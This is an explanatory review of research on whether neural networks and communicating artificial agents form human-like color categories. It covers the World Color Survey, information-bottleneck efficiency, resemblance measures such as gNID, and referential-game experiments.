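# Human-like category systems in neural networks and communicating artificial agents

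## Category systems and how a match with humans is measured

A category system divides a domain, such as color or family relations, into groups whose members share a name or a response. Every human language contains many such systems, and artificial neural networks form them too. Pairs of networks that have to communicate develop words, networks that process photographs come to respond similarly to certain colors and objects, and language models learn ways of sorting things from their training text. Some of these systems closely resemble human ones, while others work well for the networks but are unlike any a person would use.

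The matches interest cognitive scientists because they can test explanations of human categories by changing one factor at a time in an artificial system, which nobody can do in a language community. But "match" has several meanings in this research, and evidence for a match in one sense often doesn't show a match in the others.

### Human category systems

An English speaker calls the sister of either parent an aunt. A Vietnamese speaker chooses among several words, depending on whether she is the mother's or the father's sister and whether she is older or younger than that parent. Vietnamese also separates maternal from paternal grandparents and older from younger siblings, while English uses "grandmother" and "brother" for either kind (Le, Lindeman and Alhama, 2025, *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming*). Color terms also differ between languages. Many languages have a single word for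 green and blue, and Nafaanra, a language of Ghana, is listed with only three color terms in the World Color Survey (WCS), the dataset used in most research on color categories in neural networks.

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed, based on data from 20 languages, that all languages draw their basic color terms from eleven universal categories and add them in a partly fixed order. Anthropologists objected that the sample was small, that all the speakers also knew English, and that Berlin and Kay had collected their data around San Francisco. The World Color Survey (WCS) began in 1976 in response, to test the proposal in the field. As Kay and Cook recount in *World Color Survey*, fieldworkers interviewed speakers of 110 unwritten languages on location, an average of 24 per language. Each speaker named 330 color chips, shown one at a time in a fixed scrambled order. Of these, 320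 cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each as saturated as possible, and the other ten range from white through gray to black.

The languages in the survey differ greatly, but within limits. The clearest evidence comes from a simulation by Kay and Terry Regier. They rotated the naming pattern of every WCS language around the hue circle by a random angle, and repeated this 1,000 times. The centers of the categories clustered more tightly across languages in the real survey than in any of the 1,000 scrambled ones. The linguist John Lucy had complained that investigators in Berlin and Kay's tradition decided for themselves which "color" a foreign term would count as, and so found the universals they had put in. The simulation partly answers him, because a random rotation requires no such decision. The limits are only statistical, though, and Kay and Cook acknowledge that a small number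 of languages violate them.

Speakers of one language also differ among themselves. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* reports that the Hadza, a hunter-gatherer people of Tanzania, named on average only 11.7 of the 23 color tiles they saw. But when a Hadza speaker gave several tiles the same name, 74 percent of those groups fell entirely within one category familiar from other languages. So "the human system" is an idealization, even for a single village, and a network that perfectly matched a language's average speaker would match that average better than many actual speakers do.

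### Neural networks and the referential game

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another using layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and sends the result to the next layer. The weights usually start out random, so the output is noise at first. Training compares the output with a target, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, shifts all the weights slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times. The targets may be labels supplied by people. In self-supervised learning, they come from the data itself, such as a hidden part of a picture or the next word of a text, which the network has to predict. Reinforcement learning replaces the target with a score that goes up when the output was useful.

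When a trained network processes an input, the values of its units can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Inputs whose points are close together count as similar for that network. Much of the work on categories in networks examines where these points fall.

Other work, known as emergent communication, studies the codes that networks develop when they must communicate without being given a language. In a referential game, a speaker sends a message about a target and a listener must pick out or reconstruct that target. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, used a simple version with two networks. The speaker receives one of the 330 WCS chips and sends a single word from a vocabulary of 1,024. The listener receives the word together with two chips, the target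 and a distractor, and both networks are trained so that it picks the target. The words have no meaning at the start, but over many rounds the speaker comes to use some of them for particular ranges of colors.

To find the category system, the experimenters give the trained speaker each chip and record the words it produces. Chaabouni and colleagues sampled 25 words per chip because a network, like a person, may name the same color differently on different occasions.

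Whether success in a communication game favors informative words depends on the game's rules. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, let the listener choose from all 330 chips and used a reward that shrinks smoothly as the guess gets further from the target, so a near miss still earns some reward. When the reward drops more sharply, the best words for the task may not be the most informative. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, imagine a passenger with two words for guiding an inattentive driver. If the only goal is to keep the car straight, the best two words are "straight" and "veering", and the narrower the band of acceptable steering angles, the less these words convey about the angle. Words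 that split the circle of angles in half would convey more and be useful for other tasks, but would work worse for this one.

People can play communication games too. In *The color communication game* (Brown and Lindsey, 2023), 70 pairs of English speakers and 63 pairs of Somali speakers played a game in which a sender named 30 color samples and a receiver chose the sample they thought each name meant. The Somali senders used fewer color terms than the English senders. Such data let researchers compare people and networks on nearly the same task.

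### CIELAB brings human vision with it

Researchers usually represent colors to a network as numbers in CIELAB, a color space that the International Commission on Illumination defined in 1976. Its three coordinates measure lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. Its designers chose these coordinates so that the straight-line distance between two colors approximates the difference people see. The approximation is least accurate for blues, but it is good enough that manufacturers use it to check whether two batches of paint match.

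CIELAB is based on experiments in which human observers matched colored lights, and on a model of how the human visual system opposes red to green and blue to yellow. It therefore describes human perception as well as light. For example, visible wavelengths run along a line from violet to red, but CIELAB arranges hues in a circle, because people see violet shade through purple back into red. An agent whose inputs are CIELAB coordinates starts with this circular arrangement, and with information about which colors look similar to people, without having to learn either.

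CIELAB also affects more than the input. Chaabouni and colleagues used it to set how far apart the target and distractor had to be, and to measure how efficient the resulting words were. Carlsson and colleagues computed the reward from it. A human-like color system from such a game shows what communication does to a perceptual space, but it is weak evidence that a learner without human perception would arrive at the same color categories.

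### Complexity, accuracy and efficiency

Researchers most often evaluate naming systems with the information bottleneck (IB), a general method for compressing data while keeping what is relevant. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) applies it to color naming. A speaker has a color in mind, represented by a meaning m, which is a probability distribution over colors that is highest at the intended color and lower at its neighbors. The speaker chooses a word w with probability q(w|m). On hearing w, the listener averages all the meanings the speaker might have had, weighting each by how likely it is, to get a distribution m̂(u|w) over colors u.

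Two quantities describe the exchange. Complexity is the information, in bits, that words carry about the speaker's meaning:

I(M;W) = Σ p(m) q(w|m) log₂ [ q(w|m) / q(w) ]

Here the sum runs over all meanings and words, q(w) is how often the word w comes up overall, and p(m) is the communicative need, that is, how often speakers have to express the meaning m. One word for everything has a complexity of zero. Accuracy is the information that words carry about the color itself, which amounts to how far a word moves the listener away from the expectations m₀ held before hearing it:

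I(U;W) = Σ q(w) m̂(u|w) log₂ [ m̂(u|w) / m₀(u) ]

A good system has low complexity and high accuracy, but the two goals conflict. The IB objective, I(M;W) − β I(U;W), combines them into one score, in which β sets the weight given to accuracy. The best system for a given β has the lowest score.

In a toy example, four equally frequent colors lie on a ring in the order red, yellow, green, blue, so blue is next to red. Each meaning puts probability 1/2 on its own color and 1/4 on each neighbor. Suppose a language has one word for red and yellow and another for green and blue. The words are equally likely and each color always gets the same word, so complexity is exactly 1 bit. When the listener hears the first word, they average the meaning for red (1/2, 1/4, 0, 1/4) with the meaning for yellow (1/4, 1/2, 1/4, 0) and get (3/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8). Before hearing the word, the listener gave each color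 probability 1/4. The accuracy is therefore 2 × 3/8 × log₂(3/2) + 2 × 1/8 × log₂(1/2), or about 0.19 bits, and by symmetry the other word gives the same value.

If the two words instead group opposite colors, red with green and yellow with blue, complexity is still 1 bit. But accuracy is zero, because the average of the meanings for red and green is 1/4 for every color, which is what the listener already believed.

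| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | Objective at β = 3 | Objective at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all four colors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, adjacent colors together | 1 | 0.19 | 0.43 | −0.89 |
| Two words, opposite colors together | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Four words | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |

The single word has the lowest score when accuracy is given little weight, and the four words do when it is given a lot. The opposite grouping scores worse than the adjacent one at any β above zero. The adjacent grouping is still not the most accurate system possible with 1 bit of complexity, because the method also allows speakers to choose words at random. A speaker who uses a color's own word half the time and a vague catch-all otherwise also has a complexity of 1 bit and reaches 0.25 bits of accuracy.

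The adjacent grouping's advantage comes entirely from the blur. If each meaning covered only its own color, both groupings would have an accuracy of 1 bit and would score the same on the objective. This matters for domains other than color. Le and colleagues drop the blur for kinship terms, arguing that a speaker doesn't confuse one relative with another. Without the blur, there is no penalty for giving one name to two relatives who have little in common.

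The best achievable accuracy at each level of complexity forms a curve that no naming system can rise above. A system is efficient when it lies close to this curve. For color naming, Zaslavsky and colleagues found an average inefficiency score of 0.18 across languages held out of the fitting, where 0 is perfect. When they instead measured complexity by counting common color terms, the score was 0.70. A weakness is that they estimated communicative need from the naming data themselves, so the model already included some information about the naming patterns it was meant to explain. Testing it on held-out languages partly addresses this problem.

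Human systems also lie at the simple end of the curve. Carlsson and colleagues calculate that the WCS languages have complexities between 0.84 and 2.65 bits, whereas a system with a separate word for each of the 330 chips would have a complexity of about 8.4 bits if all chips came up equally often.

### Three claims that sound alike

Calling a network's color words "human-like" can mean that they are efficient, that they resemble the system of some human language, or that their boundaries match those of a particular language, such as English. People often confuse these claims, but the ring shows that a system can be efficient without resembling a human one. Shifting the adjacent grouping by one color, so that yellow goes with green and blue with red, doesn't change its complexity or accuracy. The original grouping is the familiar division into warm and cool, but no stage in Kay and Cook's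 sequence of color systems has a term that covers both red and blue. The same thing happens with the full set of chips, where Carlsson and colleagues found many efficient systems unlike any in the WCS.

Resemblance therefore needs its own measure, and the usual one is gNID, for generalized normalized information distance. It asks how well one could predict the word an item has in one system from its word in the other. For two systems W and V with sharp boundaries it is

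1 − I(W;V) / max[ H(W), H(V) ]

where H is the entropy of a system's words, in other words how many bits it takes on average to specify one of them. Identical systems score 0 even if all their labels differ, since gNID compares only the groupings. The warm-cool grouping of the ring and its shifted version score 1, the maximum: knowing that a color is "warm" doesn't help at all in guessing its word in the shifted system. The generalized form extends this to fuzzy naming.

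Real scores fall in between, and what counts as low is a matter of judgment. In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) compared the names Dutch speakers give to bottles, boxes and other containers with the theoretically optimal system and found a gNID of 0.11. Versions of the Dutch system with the containers shuffled averaged 0.59. Carlsson and colleagues set the threshold between similar and dissimilar color systems at 0.29, the smallest value among the pairs they had chosen to illustrate dissimilarity.

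A low gNID can support either claim about human likeness, depending on which languages the network is compared with. If it is compared with English alone, a low value suggests that its category boundaries resemble those of English. The more common practice is to compute gNID against all 110 WCS languages and keep the lowest value. This is the right way to test whether a system resembles some human system, but it is lenient, because even a fairly arbitrary system will be close to at least one of 110 languages. The result means little unless the lowest value is also reported for random systems.

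### Comparing similarity when there are no words

Many networks, including some vision networks, have no output that could be called a word. For these networks, researchers compare how similarly the network represents different items with how similar people find them.

Representational similarity analysis compares two lists of differences between pairs of items. The first list gives the distance between each pair's points in the network, and the second comes from human judgments or CIELAB distances. The 330 chips yield 54,285 pairs. The correlation between the lists measures the match. Because the method uses only distances, it can compare a network with thousands of units to a color space with three coordinates. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a related method, centered kernel alignment. To check it, the researchers replaced the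 network's activity with CIELAB coordinates, which scored high, and with shuffled or random coordinates, which scored near zero. The number of items can also distort the score, so before comparing a set of 122 colors with one of more than 4,000, they reduced the larger set to 122 colors and repeated this for a total of five samples.

A high correlation shows only that roughly the same things are similar for the network and for people. It can't show where either places the boundaries between categories. For example, speakers of a language with one word for green and blue can see much the same similarities between colors as English speakers do, but divide the colors into different categories.

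In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three items and picks the one least like the others, which implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair. To test a network, experimenters find the two items whose points are closest and count the third as its choice. Random guessing would agree with people a third of the time. A hundred objects make 161,700 triples, so experimenters usually collect choices for a sample of them and fit a map of the objects that predicts those choices. Nobody has to say in what respect the items differ, and clusters in the map may suggest categories that no one put there. Agreement on this task is again evidence of resemblance, here in the choices people actually make. The task can't reveal the category boundaries of a particular language unless the choices shift sharply at those boundaries.

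Linear probes are the easiest of these tools to over-interpret. The researcher freezes the network, records its activity for many items with labels such as "green" and "blue", and trains a simple classifier to recover the labels from the activity. The classifier can only separate the labels with a flat surface through the space of points. If it succeeds on new items, the network's activity contains the distinction in an accessible form. But the researcher chose that distinction, and a probe for another boundary, such as one halfway into the greens, might do just as well. A probe could even separate most greens from most blues using raw CIELAB coordinates, without a network. Recovering an English boundary from a network's activity therefore doesn't show that the network itself groups colors that way. The evidence is stronger when the same probe does worse on the raw inputs or on an untrained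 network, or when shifted boundaries are harder to recover.

None of the methods in this group bears on efficiency, which is a property of words in use.

### Where a match could come from

Suppose that a network's categories do resemble human ones. There are three candidate causes.

The resemblance may come from structure in the world. Things in nature are not spread evenly over the possible colors or shapes, so any learner that has to deal with them might divide them in the same places. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* applies this idea by finding the few color categories that would best help someone guess what an object is, such as an apple or a banana, from its average color in a photograph. The resulting categories bear some relation to those of natural languages. But people took the photographs and chose the 91 kinds of object to be told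 apart, so the data also reflect human choices.

The second candidate explanation for a match with humans is human-derived data or input formats. Text, captions and labels contain human categories explicitly, while the CIELAB color space reflects human perception less obviously. A network that gets its categories this way has inherited them from humans, however close the match.

The remaining candidate is inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. It comes from the network's design or how it trains. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) describes experiments in which networks learned artificial color systems more accurately when the categories were more convex. In a more convex category, a color that lies between two members is more likely to be a member too. Human color categories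 are mostly convex, and a shared preference of learners might explain why. The networks had no earlier training to bias them, but they received their colors in the CIELAB color space, and the experiments measured convexity in that same space.

Experimenters can separate the causes only by varying one while holding the others constant. They can give the same network its colors in a format based less on human vision, keep the inputs and change the architecture, or keep both and shuffle which colors go with which objects. This separation is nearly impossible for some systems. For example, a language model trained only on text learned about the colors of fruit from people who had already seen the fruit and named its color.

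## Color words invented by two neural agents

A referential game is about the simplest setting in which networks can form color categories. The networks receive no color words or category boundaries, and they use words only to tell one color from another. Any resemblance to human naming must therefore come from the game, the networks or the way the colors are encoded as input.

### Success in the game as the only training signal

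Chaabouni and colleagues gave the speaker each chip as three CIELAB coordinates. The speaker passes these through three layers of 1,000 units and assigns a probability to each of its 1,024 words. The listener receives one word drawn from these probabilities and estimates which of the two chips it sees is the target. Training depends only on that estimate, so it doesn't reward the agents for using few words or for putting similar colors under the same word. The agents could have given each of the 330 chips its own name, since they had more words than chips.

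The experimenters varied how hard the colors were to tell apart, reasoning that an industrial society, with its dyed and painted goods, may need finer distinctions than other societies do. They ranked the distances between all pairs of chips and chose a percentile as the minimum distance between target and distractor. At the 50th percentile, for example, the closer half of the pairs never appeared. The networks failed to learn the game below the 20th percentile. The experimenters then tried seven settings from the 20th to the 80th percentile, with 20 random sets of starting weights for each, and kept the runs in which the listener was right at least 95 percent of the time. The results describe only the 60 of 140 runs that met this threshold.

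The successful systems lay close to the information bottleneck (IB) curve, and their inefficiency fell within the range of human languages. Their complexity ran from 0.84 to 2.8 bits, almost the same as the 0.84 to 2.65 bits that Carlsson and colleagues calculated for the WCS languages. Games with finer distinctions tended to produce more complex systems, although no two settings differed significantly. No pair of agents settled on just two words, even when two words were enough to solve the game. Human languages with only two color terms are also extremely rare, and Chaabouni and colleagues say they can't explain either pattern.

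The agents might have kept their systems simple because the game did not require more complex ones. To check this, the team built artificial systems with a clustering algorithm that divides the color space into overlapping groups, and treated each group as a word. They then let an ideal listener play the game with these words.

| Minimum distance (percentile) | Simplest clustering with 100% success | Complexity of best networks | Success of best networks |
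|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.39 bits | 2.50 bits | 95.45% |
| 50 | 3.75 bits | 2.68 bits | 98.79% |
| 80 | 3.12 bits | 2.24 bits | 98.78% |

At the 50th percentile, the clustering code uses about one bit more than the networks' code and succeeds in the remaining 1.21 percent of rounds. A perfect code might need less than 3.75 bits, since the clustering algorithm wasn't designed for this game. But the comparison shows that better codes existed and that training for success didn't lead the networks to them, so something other than the demands of the game kept their vocabularies small.

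### What happens when the words become less discrete

Chaabouni and colleagues suspected the channel. A word is discrete: the speaker sends one or another, with nothing in between. This is awkward for training, because a small adjustment to the speaker's weights usually leaves the chosen word unchanged. There are two common ways around the problem. In the first, called REINFORCE, the speaker sends a single word, and training makes that word more or less likely for that color depending on how the round went. The other, Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the word during training with a mixture of all the words:

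y = softmax[ (g + log p) / τ ]

Here p is the speaker's list of word probabilities, g is random noise, and softmax rescales the results so they are positive and add up to 1. The temperature τ determines how mixed the message is. Suppose the speaker gives three words probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If we ignore the noise, the listener receives exactly these numbers at a temperature of 1, about 0.38, 0.32 and 0.29 at a temperature of 10, and practically 1, 0 and 0 at a temperature of 0.1. A mixture can carry much more information than a single word, because small differences in the amounts can convey small differences in color. After training, the speaker has to send single words in every condition.

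With the minimum distance fixed at the 50th percentile, the fully discrete method produced the simplest systems. Under Gumbel-Softmax, complexity rose with the temperature, to levels not found in human languages. The systems also became less efficient, most clearly at a temperature of 10, where they were less accurate than they could have been for the amount of information they used.

Two details strengthen the evidence for the effect of discreteness. The REINFORCE training included a bonus for varied word use, which should have pushed those systems toward greater complexity. The fully discrete runs also failed more often, which the team attributes to a stronger pressure toward simplicity. If so, the discarded runs would probably have produced even simpler codes, and leaving them out understates the effect. However, the 60 runs described above used Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 1, so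 their training wasn't fully discrete.

Larger speakers developed simpler systems, but only when the channel was discrete. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the codes were simple because small networks can't learn complicated ones. Chaabouni and colleagues suggest that sending information through a discrete channel is difficult, and that a more capable speaker uses its extra capacity to find a code that requires sending less information.

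### How much human biology is left in the experiment

From these results, Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient color categories are a general property of discrete communication and don't depend on specific biological constraints of humans. They reason that engineers developed such networks for practical purposes, without modeling human thought. The networks don't get tired and have no reason to save effort. If they still develop efficient and simple systems, a human tendency to save effort can't be the only explanation for such systems.

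That argument works for effort, but "biology" also includes color vision. The agents' inputs, the choice of distractors and the efficiency measure all use CIELAB, a color space based on human color vision. The team varied the channel, the difficulty of the game and the size of the networks, but not the color space.

The experiment supports the conclusion that agents with a human-like sense of which colors are similar can develop efficient color naming when they communicate through a discrete channel, even without human limits on effort. Human color similarity isn't sufficient by itself, since agents with the same CIELAB inputs became inefficient when their messages were continuous.

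The other problem is that a system's distance from the IB curve doesn't measure its similarity to human systems. Chaabouni and colleagues compared the agents' divisions of the color space directly with human ones and found "partial differences but also important commonalities". The main commonality was that both agents' and humans' categories tend to be convex.

### Guessing the color from the word alone

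Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) had measured the resemblance a year earlier in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*. They used a harder game in which the listener sees no candidates and has to pick the color from all 330 chips, given only the word. The reward is exp(−0.001 d²), where d is the CIELAB distance between the guess and the target. An exact guess earns 1, a guess 10 units away earns 0.90, and a guess 50 units away earns 0.08. The networks were tiny, with 20 units in their hidden layer and at most 50 words.

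This team controlled vocabulary size with noise. In 250 runs at ten noise levels, they randomly shifted each color before the speaker saw it, much as a tree's color shifts with the season and the light. The agents used fewer words as this noise increased, since exact color terms are of little use for things whose color keeps changing. Noise in the messages also reduced the number of words, steeply at first and then more slowly.

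The speakers could send mixtures of words during training, but the noise in the messages easily garbled mixtures, so they also learned to put nearly all the weight on one word. This may be why Kågebäck and colleagues got much the same categories from fully discrete training as from training with mixtures, whereas the training method made a large difference in the experiment by Chaabouni's team. In both experiments, the agents developed a limited set of words when the channel couldn't reliably carry fine gradations.

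For a given number of words, the agents communicated about as efficiently as WCS languages do, but their color systems did not closely resemble human ones. The team measured resemblance with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how often two systems agree about whether a pair of chips shares a word. The index is 1 for identical systems and about 0 for random ones. The team compared only systems with the same number of terms, from three to eleven. Human languages had an average index of 0.45 to 0.72 with one another, but only 0.17 to 0.32 with the agents' systems.

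The team also grouped the chips with a clustering method that used only their distances in CIELAB color space, without any communication. At every vocabulary size, these clusters were closer to human color categories than the agents' were, scoring between 0.27 and 0.42 against human languages. The game therefore added no resemblance beyond what grouping similar colors already produces.

The agents had particular trouble with lightness. Human languages with few color terms separate light colors from dark ones, but agents with few words didn't even distinguish light gray from dark gray. Kågebäck and colleagues point out that the WCS chips vary less in lightness than in the other two dimensions, so adding equal noise to all three may have blurred lightness the most. The order in which the agents acquired words also didn't match Berlin and Kay's sequence well, although new words tended to split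 existing categories, as they do in human languages. The team thinks the remaining differences from human color naming probably reflect aspects of human color perception and the environment that the agents lack. This explanation is in tension with the claim that biology isn't needed, even though both teams found near-human efficiency.

### Rewarding informative and simple words directly

In both of these games, efficiency was a by-product. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, made it part of the goal. Their agents maximize

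λ_U × utility − λ_I × distortion − λ_C × complexity

Utility is success in the game. Distortion is the distance between the color the speaker saw and the color the listener reconstructs from the word, so low distortion means the words are informative. Complexity is defined as in IB, and the three λ values weight the three terms.

The complexity of a network's words is hard to calculate, so the team designed a method, the Vector-Quantized Variational Information Bottleneck (VQ-VIB), in which training can limit it. The speaker converts a color into a bell-shaped distribution over a continuous space and draws a point from it. Each word is also a point in this space, and the speaker sends the word closest to the drawn point. Training penalizes each color's distribution for departing from a single standard distribution. If all colors had that distribution, neither the drawn point nor the word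 would reveal anything about the color, so a stronger penalty makes communication simpler.

Because the words have positions, similar colors can get neighboring words. In the 2022 experiments, the distances between words accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the distances between the colors they named, compared with 76 percent for agents whose words were unrelated symbols.

In the color game of the 2025 journal version, Tucker and colleagues first trained the agents with a small penalty on complexity, then gradually increased it. The agents used fewer and fewer words, down to five broad categories at one of the simpler stages. Their systems stayed just below the IB curve and covered the whole range of complexities in the WCS. For example, a complex early system resembled Chiquitano's, and a simpler later one resembled Ifugao's.

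To measure the match, the team found the most similar agent system for each WCS language and averaged the gNID values, where 0 means identical.

| Artificial systems | Average gNID to WCS languages (spread) |
|---|---|
| VQ-VIB, trained on all three terms | 0.151 (0.00) |
| Theoretically optimal IB systems | 0.18 (0.10) |
| Words with positions, no reward for informative or simple words | 0.38 (0.15) |
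| Unrelated symbols, no reward for informative or simple words | 0.42 (0.16) |

This is a much closer match than training on game success alone produced, and the score is well below 0.29, the threshold Carlsson's team used for dissimilar systems. The design of the words seems to matter less than the training goal, because agents with unrelated symbols did about as well once their training included all three terms. The small lead over the optimal IB systems is less certain because those systems vary widely.

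The method of comparison probably also helped VQ-VIB, which produced a long series of systems of varying complexity, so each human language could be matched with the best of them. Agents trained only on success offered fewer systems to choose from, because their systems varied only when the experimenters changed the maximum number of words. Averaging the best matches shows that most human languages have a similar agent system somewhere in the series, but not that most of the agents' systems resemble a human language.

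These agents also received more information derived from people than those of Chaabouni's team. Tucker and colleagues took the CIELAB representation and the frequency of each color from Zaslavsky and colleagues, who had estimated the frequencies from human naming data. Tucker's team added a small penalty for spreading messages over many words, because it made the systems more human-like at a given complexity. The low gNID is therefore good evidence that balancing success, informativeness and simplicity can reproduce human naming systems when the inputs already reflect human perception and naming.

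### Replacing the human hue curve with a flat one

The most direct way to find out what human vision contributes is to remove it from the agents and see what changes, as earlier researchers did with much simpler agents.

Their work builds on Steels and Belpaeme's *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories Through Language* (2005). Steels and Belpaeme built populations of agents based on three views of human categories, to find out which mechanisms would give a population categories similar enough for its members to communicate. Nativism holds that categories are largely inborn, empiricism that each person learns them from the environment, and culturalism that language helps to shape them. Steels and Belpaeme didn't claim to settle which view is true of people. Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objected that their procedure left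 out much of the variation between people who categorize colors, including differences in what they perceive.

*Modeling the emergence of universality in color naming patterns* (Baronchelli, Gong and colleagues, 2009) uses the Category Game, which reduces color to hue, represented by a number between 0 and 1. The agents follow a few fixed rules and contain no neural networks. Each agent starts with one unnamed category that covers the whole range. In each round, two agents drawn from the population, a speaker and a listener, see at least two hues, and the speaker has to name one of them. If the speaker's category for that hue also contains another hue in the scene, the speaker splits the category into new ones, each of which keeps the old words and gets a new word of its own. The speaker then says the name that most recently worked for the category, or the new word if the category is new.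 The listener guesses which hue the speaker meant, and both agents update their words based on whether the guess was right.

The agents soon develop many small categories and many competing synonyms. Then the synonyms die out, and successful words spread to neighboring categories, merging them into larger ones with a single name. After about 10,000 games per agent, the population largely agrees on roughly 10 to 20 words, and the system stays almost unchanged for a very long time.

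The model includes only one feature of human vision, a curve showing how the just noticeable difference varies across the spectrum. The just noticeable difference is the smallest difference in wavelength that people can detect, and two hues in a scene are never closer together than this. Baronchelli and colleagues compared populations that had the human curve with populations that had a flat one, set to the human average of 0.0143. The flat curve kept overall precision the same but removed the variation across the spectrum.

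With the flat curve, each population still developed a shared system of about the same size, but separate populations were less similar to one another. Their categories were about 1.14 times as scattered as those of populations with the human curve. Kay and Regier had found the same ratio when they compared randomly rotated WCS languages with the real ones. Communication was enough for categories and shared words to appear, but the uneven human curve made unconnected populations put their categories in similar places.

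The agreement between the two ratios is easy to overrate, because the ratios measure how much clustering there is, not where it occurs. Populations could resemble each other as much as human languages do while agreeing on boundaries that no human language has. *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* (Baronchelli, Loreto and Puglisi, 2013), a later study, suggests that this is a real possibility. It reports tests of six artificial curves. Curves with more bumps than the human one made populations too similar, so the result does depend on the curve's shape. But an inverted human curve, with high precision where people have low precision, did only somewhat worse than the real one.

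The 2013 study also shows that the hue-discrimination curve only weakly influences where category centers form. Of 5,000 simulated populations with the human curve, about 1,300 ended up with 14 categories. Some of these had centers far from the typical ones, because early accidents had become conventions that later games preserved. Centers were more common where the agents' hue discrimination was finer, but the ends of the spectrum also influenced their positions, even when the curve was flat. The ends had this effect because the model treats hue as a line, whereas people see it as a circle.

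Gong, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation*, used another agent model to compare the effects of perception and cultural transmission. They too found that when colors were presented in a way that reflects human perception, the agents' color categories formed a pattern much like that of the World Color Survey. Both results are evidence that communication alone does not explain human color categories.

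### Agents that start with English color words

The agents described so far name a color the same way whatever else is in view, but people adapt their words to the alternatives. Someone may call a chip "green" when the other chips are red and blue, but "sage" when they are other greens. An experimenter who maps how a speaker's words divide the color space therefore learns only part of how well those words work.

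Carlsson and Dubhashi (2023), in *Pragmatic Reasoning in Structured Signaling Games*, gave agents the naming data of World Color Survey (WCS) languages and let them reason about how a listener would interpret each word. After one or two steps of this reasoning, the agents came very close to the information bottleneck (IB) limit, provided they treated confusing two similar colors as a smaller mistake than confusing two different ones. Agents that ignored color similarity moved away from the limit as they reasoned further. In agents trained from scratch, more reasoning about each other made the underlying word meanings more ambiguous, yet the agents that took color similarity into account communicated more accurately, so an ambiguous vocabulary can be part of efficient communication.

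Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025), in *NeLLCom-Lex*, taught agents English color words before having them communicate. The training data came from a game in which people described one of three colors to a partner, and included only the 15,434 rounds that succeeded with a single word. After learning to imitate these people, the agents played the game with each other and were rewarded for success. Some speaker agents saw all three colors, while others saw only the target.

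The speakers that saw the distractors learned to use narrower terms when the colors were similar, as people do, but the effect was about a quarter as strong as in the human data. After imitation alone, they used an average of 12.7 color words for the test colors. Playing the game raised this to 34.5, compared with 49 in the human data. When the agents practiced only on similar colors, "pink" covered a much smaller range of colors than when they practiced only on very different ones. The team had expected practice on these easy scenes to produce a coarser vocabulary overall, but it didn't.

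The main failure was that the words lost their English meanings. For each name, the team measured the CIELAB distance between the average color the agents gave it and the average color people gave it. For speakers that saw the distractors throughout, this distance rose from 20.3 after imitation to 47.3 after the game. Under the reward formula of Kågebäck's team, a guess 47.3 units from the target would earn only 0.11. Before the game, one agent used "olive" for a chip that people called "sage". After the game, it called the same chip "purple". The reward depended only on whether the partner picked the right color, so agents weren't penalized for changing what the words meant.

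The shapes of the categories also got worse. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, measured convexity by drawing the smallest convex region around all the colors with a given name and calculating how much of that region the name covers. They suspected that two agents that only talk to each other develop private conventions, so they also trained speakers with 5 or 30 listeners in turn. Separately, they repeated examples of rare color words during the imitation stage until each word had at least 100 or 200 examples.

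| Training | Words used | Convexity | Drift from English | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.6 | 0.60 | 10.31 | 87% |
| Game with 1 listener | 31.8 | 0.24 | 39.69 | 94% |
| Same, rare words repeated to 200 | 42.6 | 0.20 | 27.11 | 94% |
| Game with 30 listeners | 21.7 | 0.31 | 49.19 | 92% |
| Same, rare words repeated to 100 | 29.7 | 0.37 | 37.72 | 92% |
| English speakers | 49.0 | 0.32 | none | 100% |

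The English speakers' success rate is perfect because failed rounds were excluded from their data. Zhang and colleagues consider 30 listeners with moderate repetition the best compromise, but no version does well on everything, and playing the game made the agents less like people in some respects. Before the game, they adjusted their words to the difficulty of the scene as strongly as people do, but afterward only about half to three quarters as strongly. Having more listeners made the categories more compact but didn't restore their English meanings. With 30 listeners and no repetition, the agents' categories came within 0.01 of the English speakers' convexity but drifted further from their English meanings than in any other version.

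## Color words passed down through generations of neural agents

In the experiments described so far, a color system lasted only as long as one set of agents. Human color words outlive their speakers, because children learn them from adults and later pass them on. A child hears names for only some colors and has to guess the rest. If most learners' guesses are biased in the same way, even a slight bias can change a language considerably over many generations.

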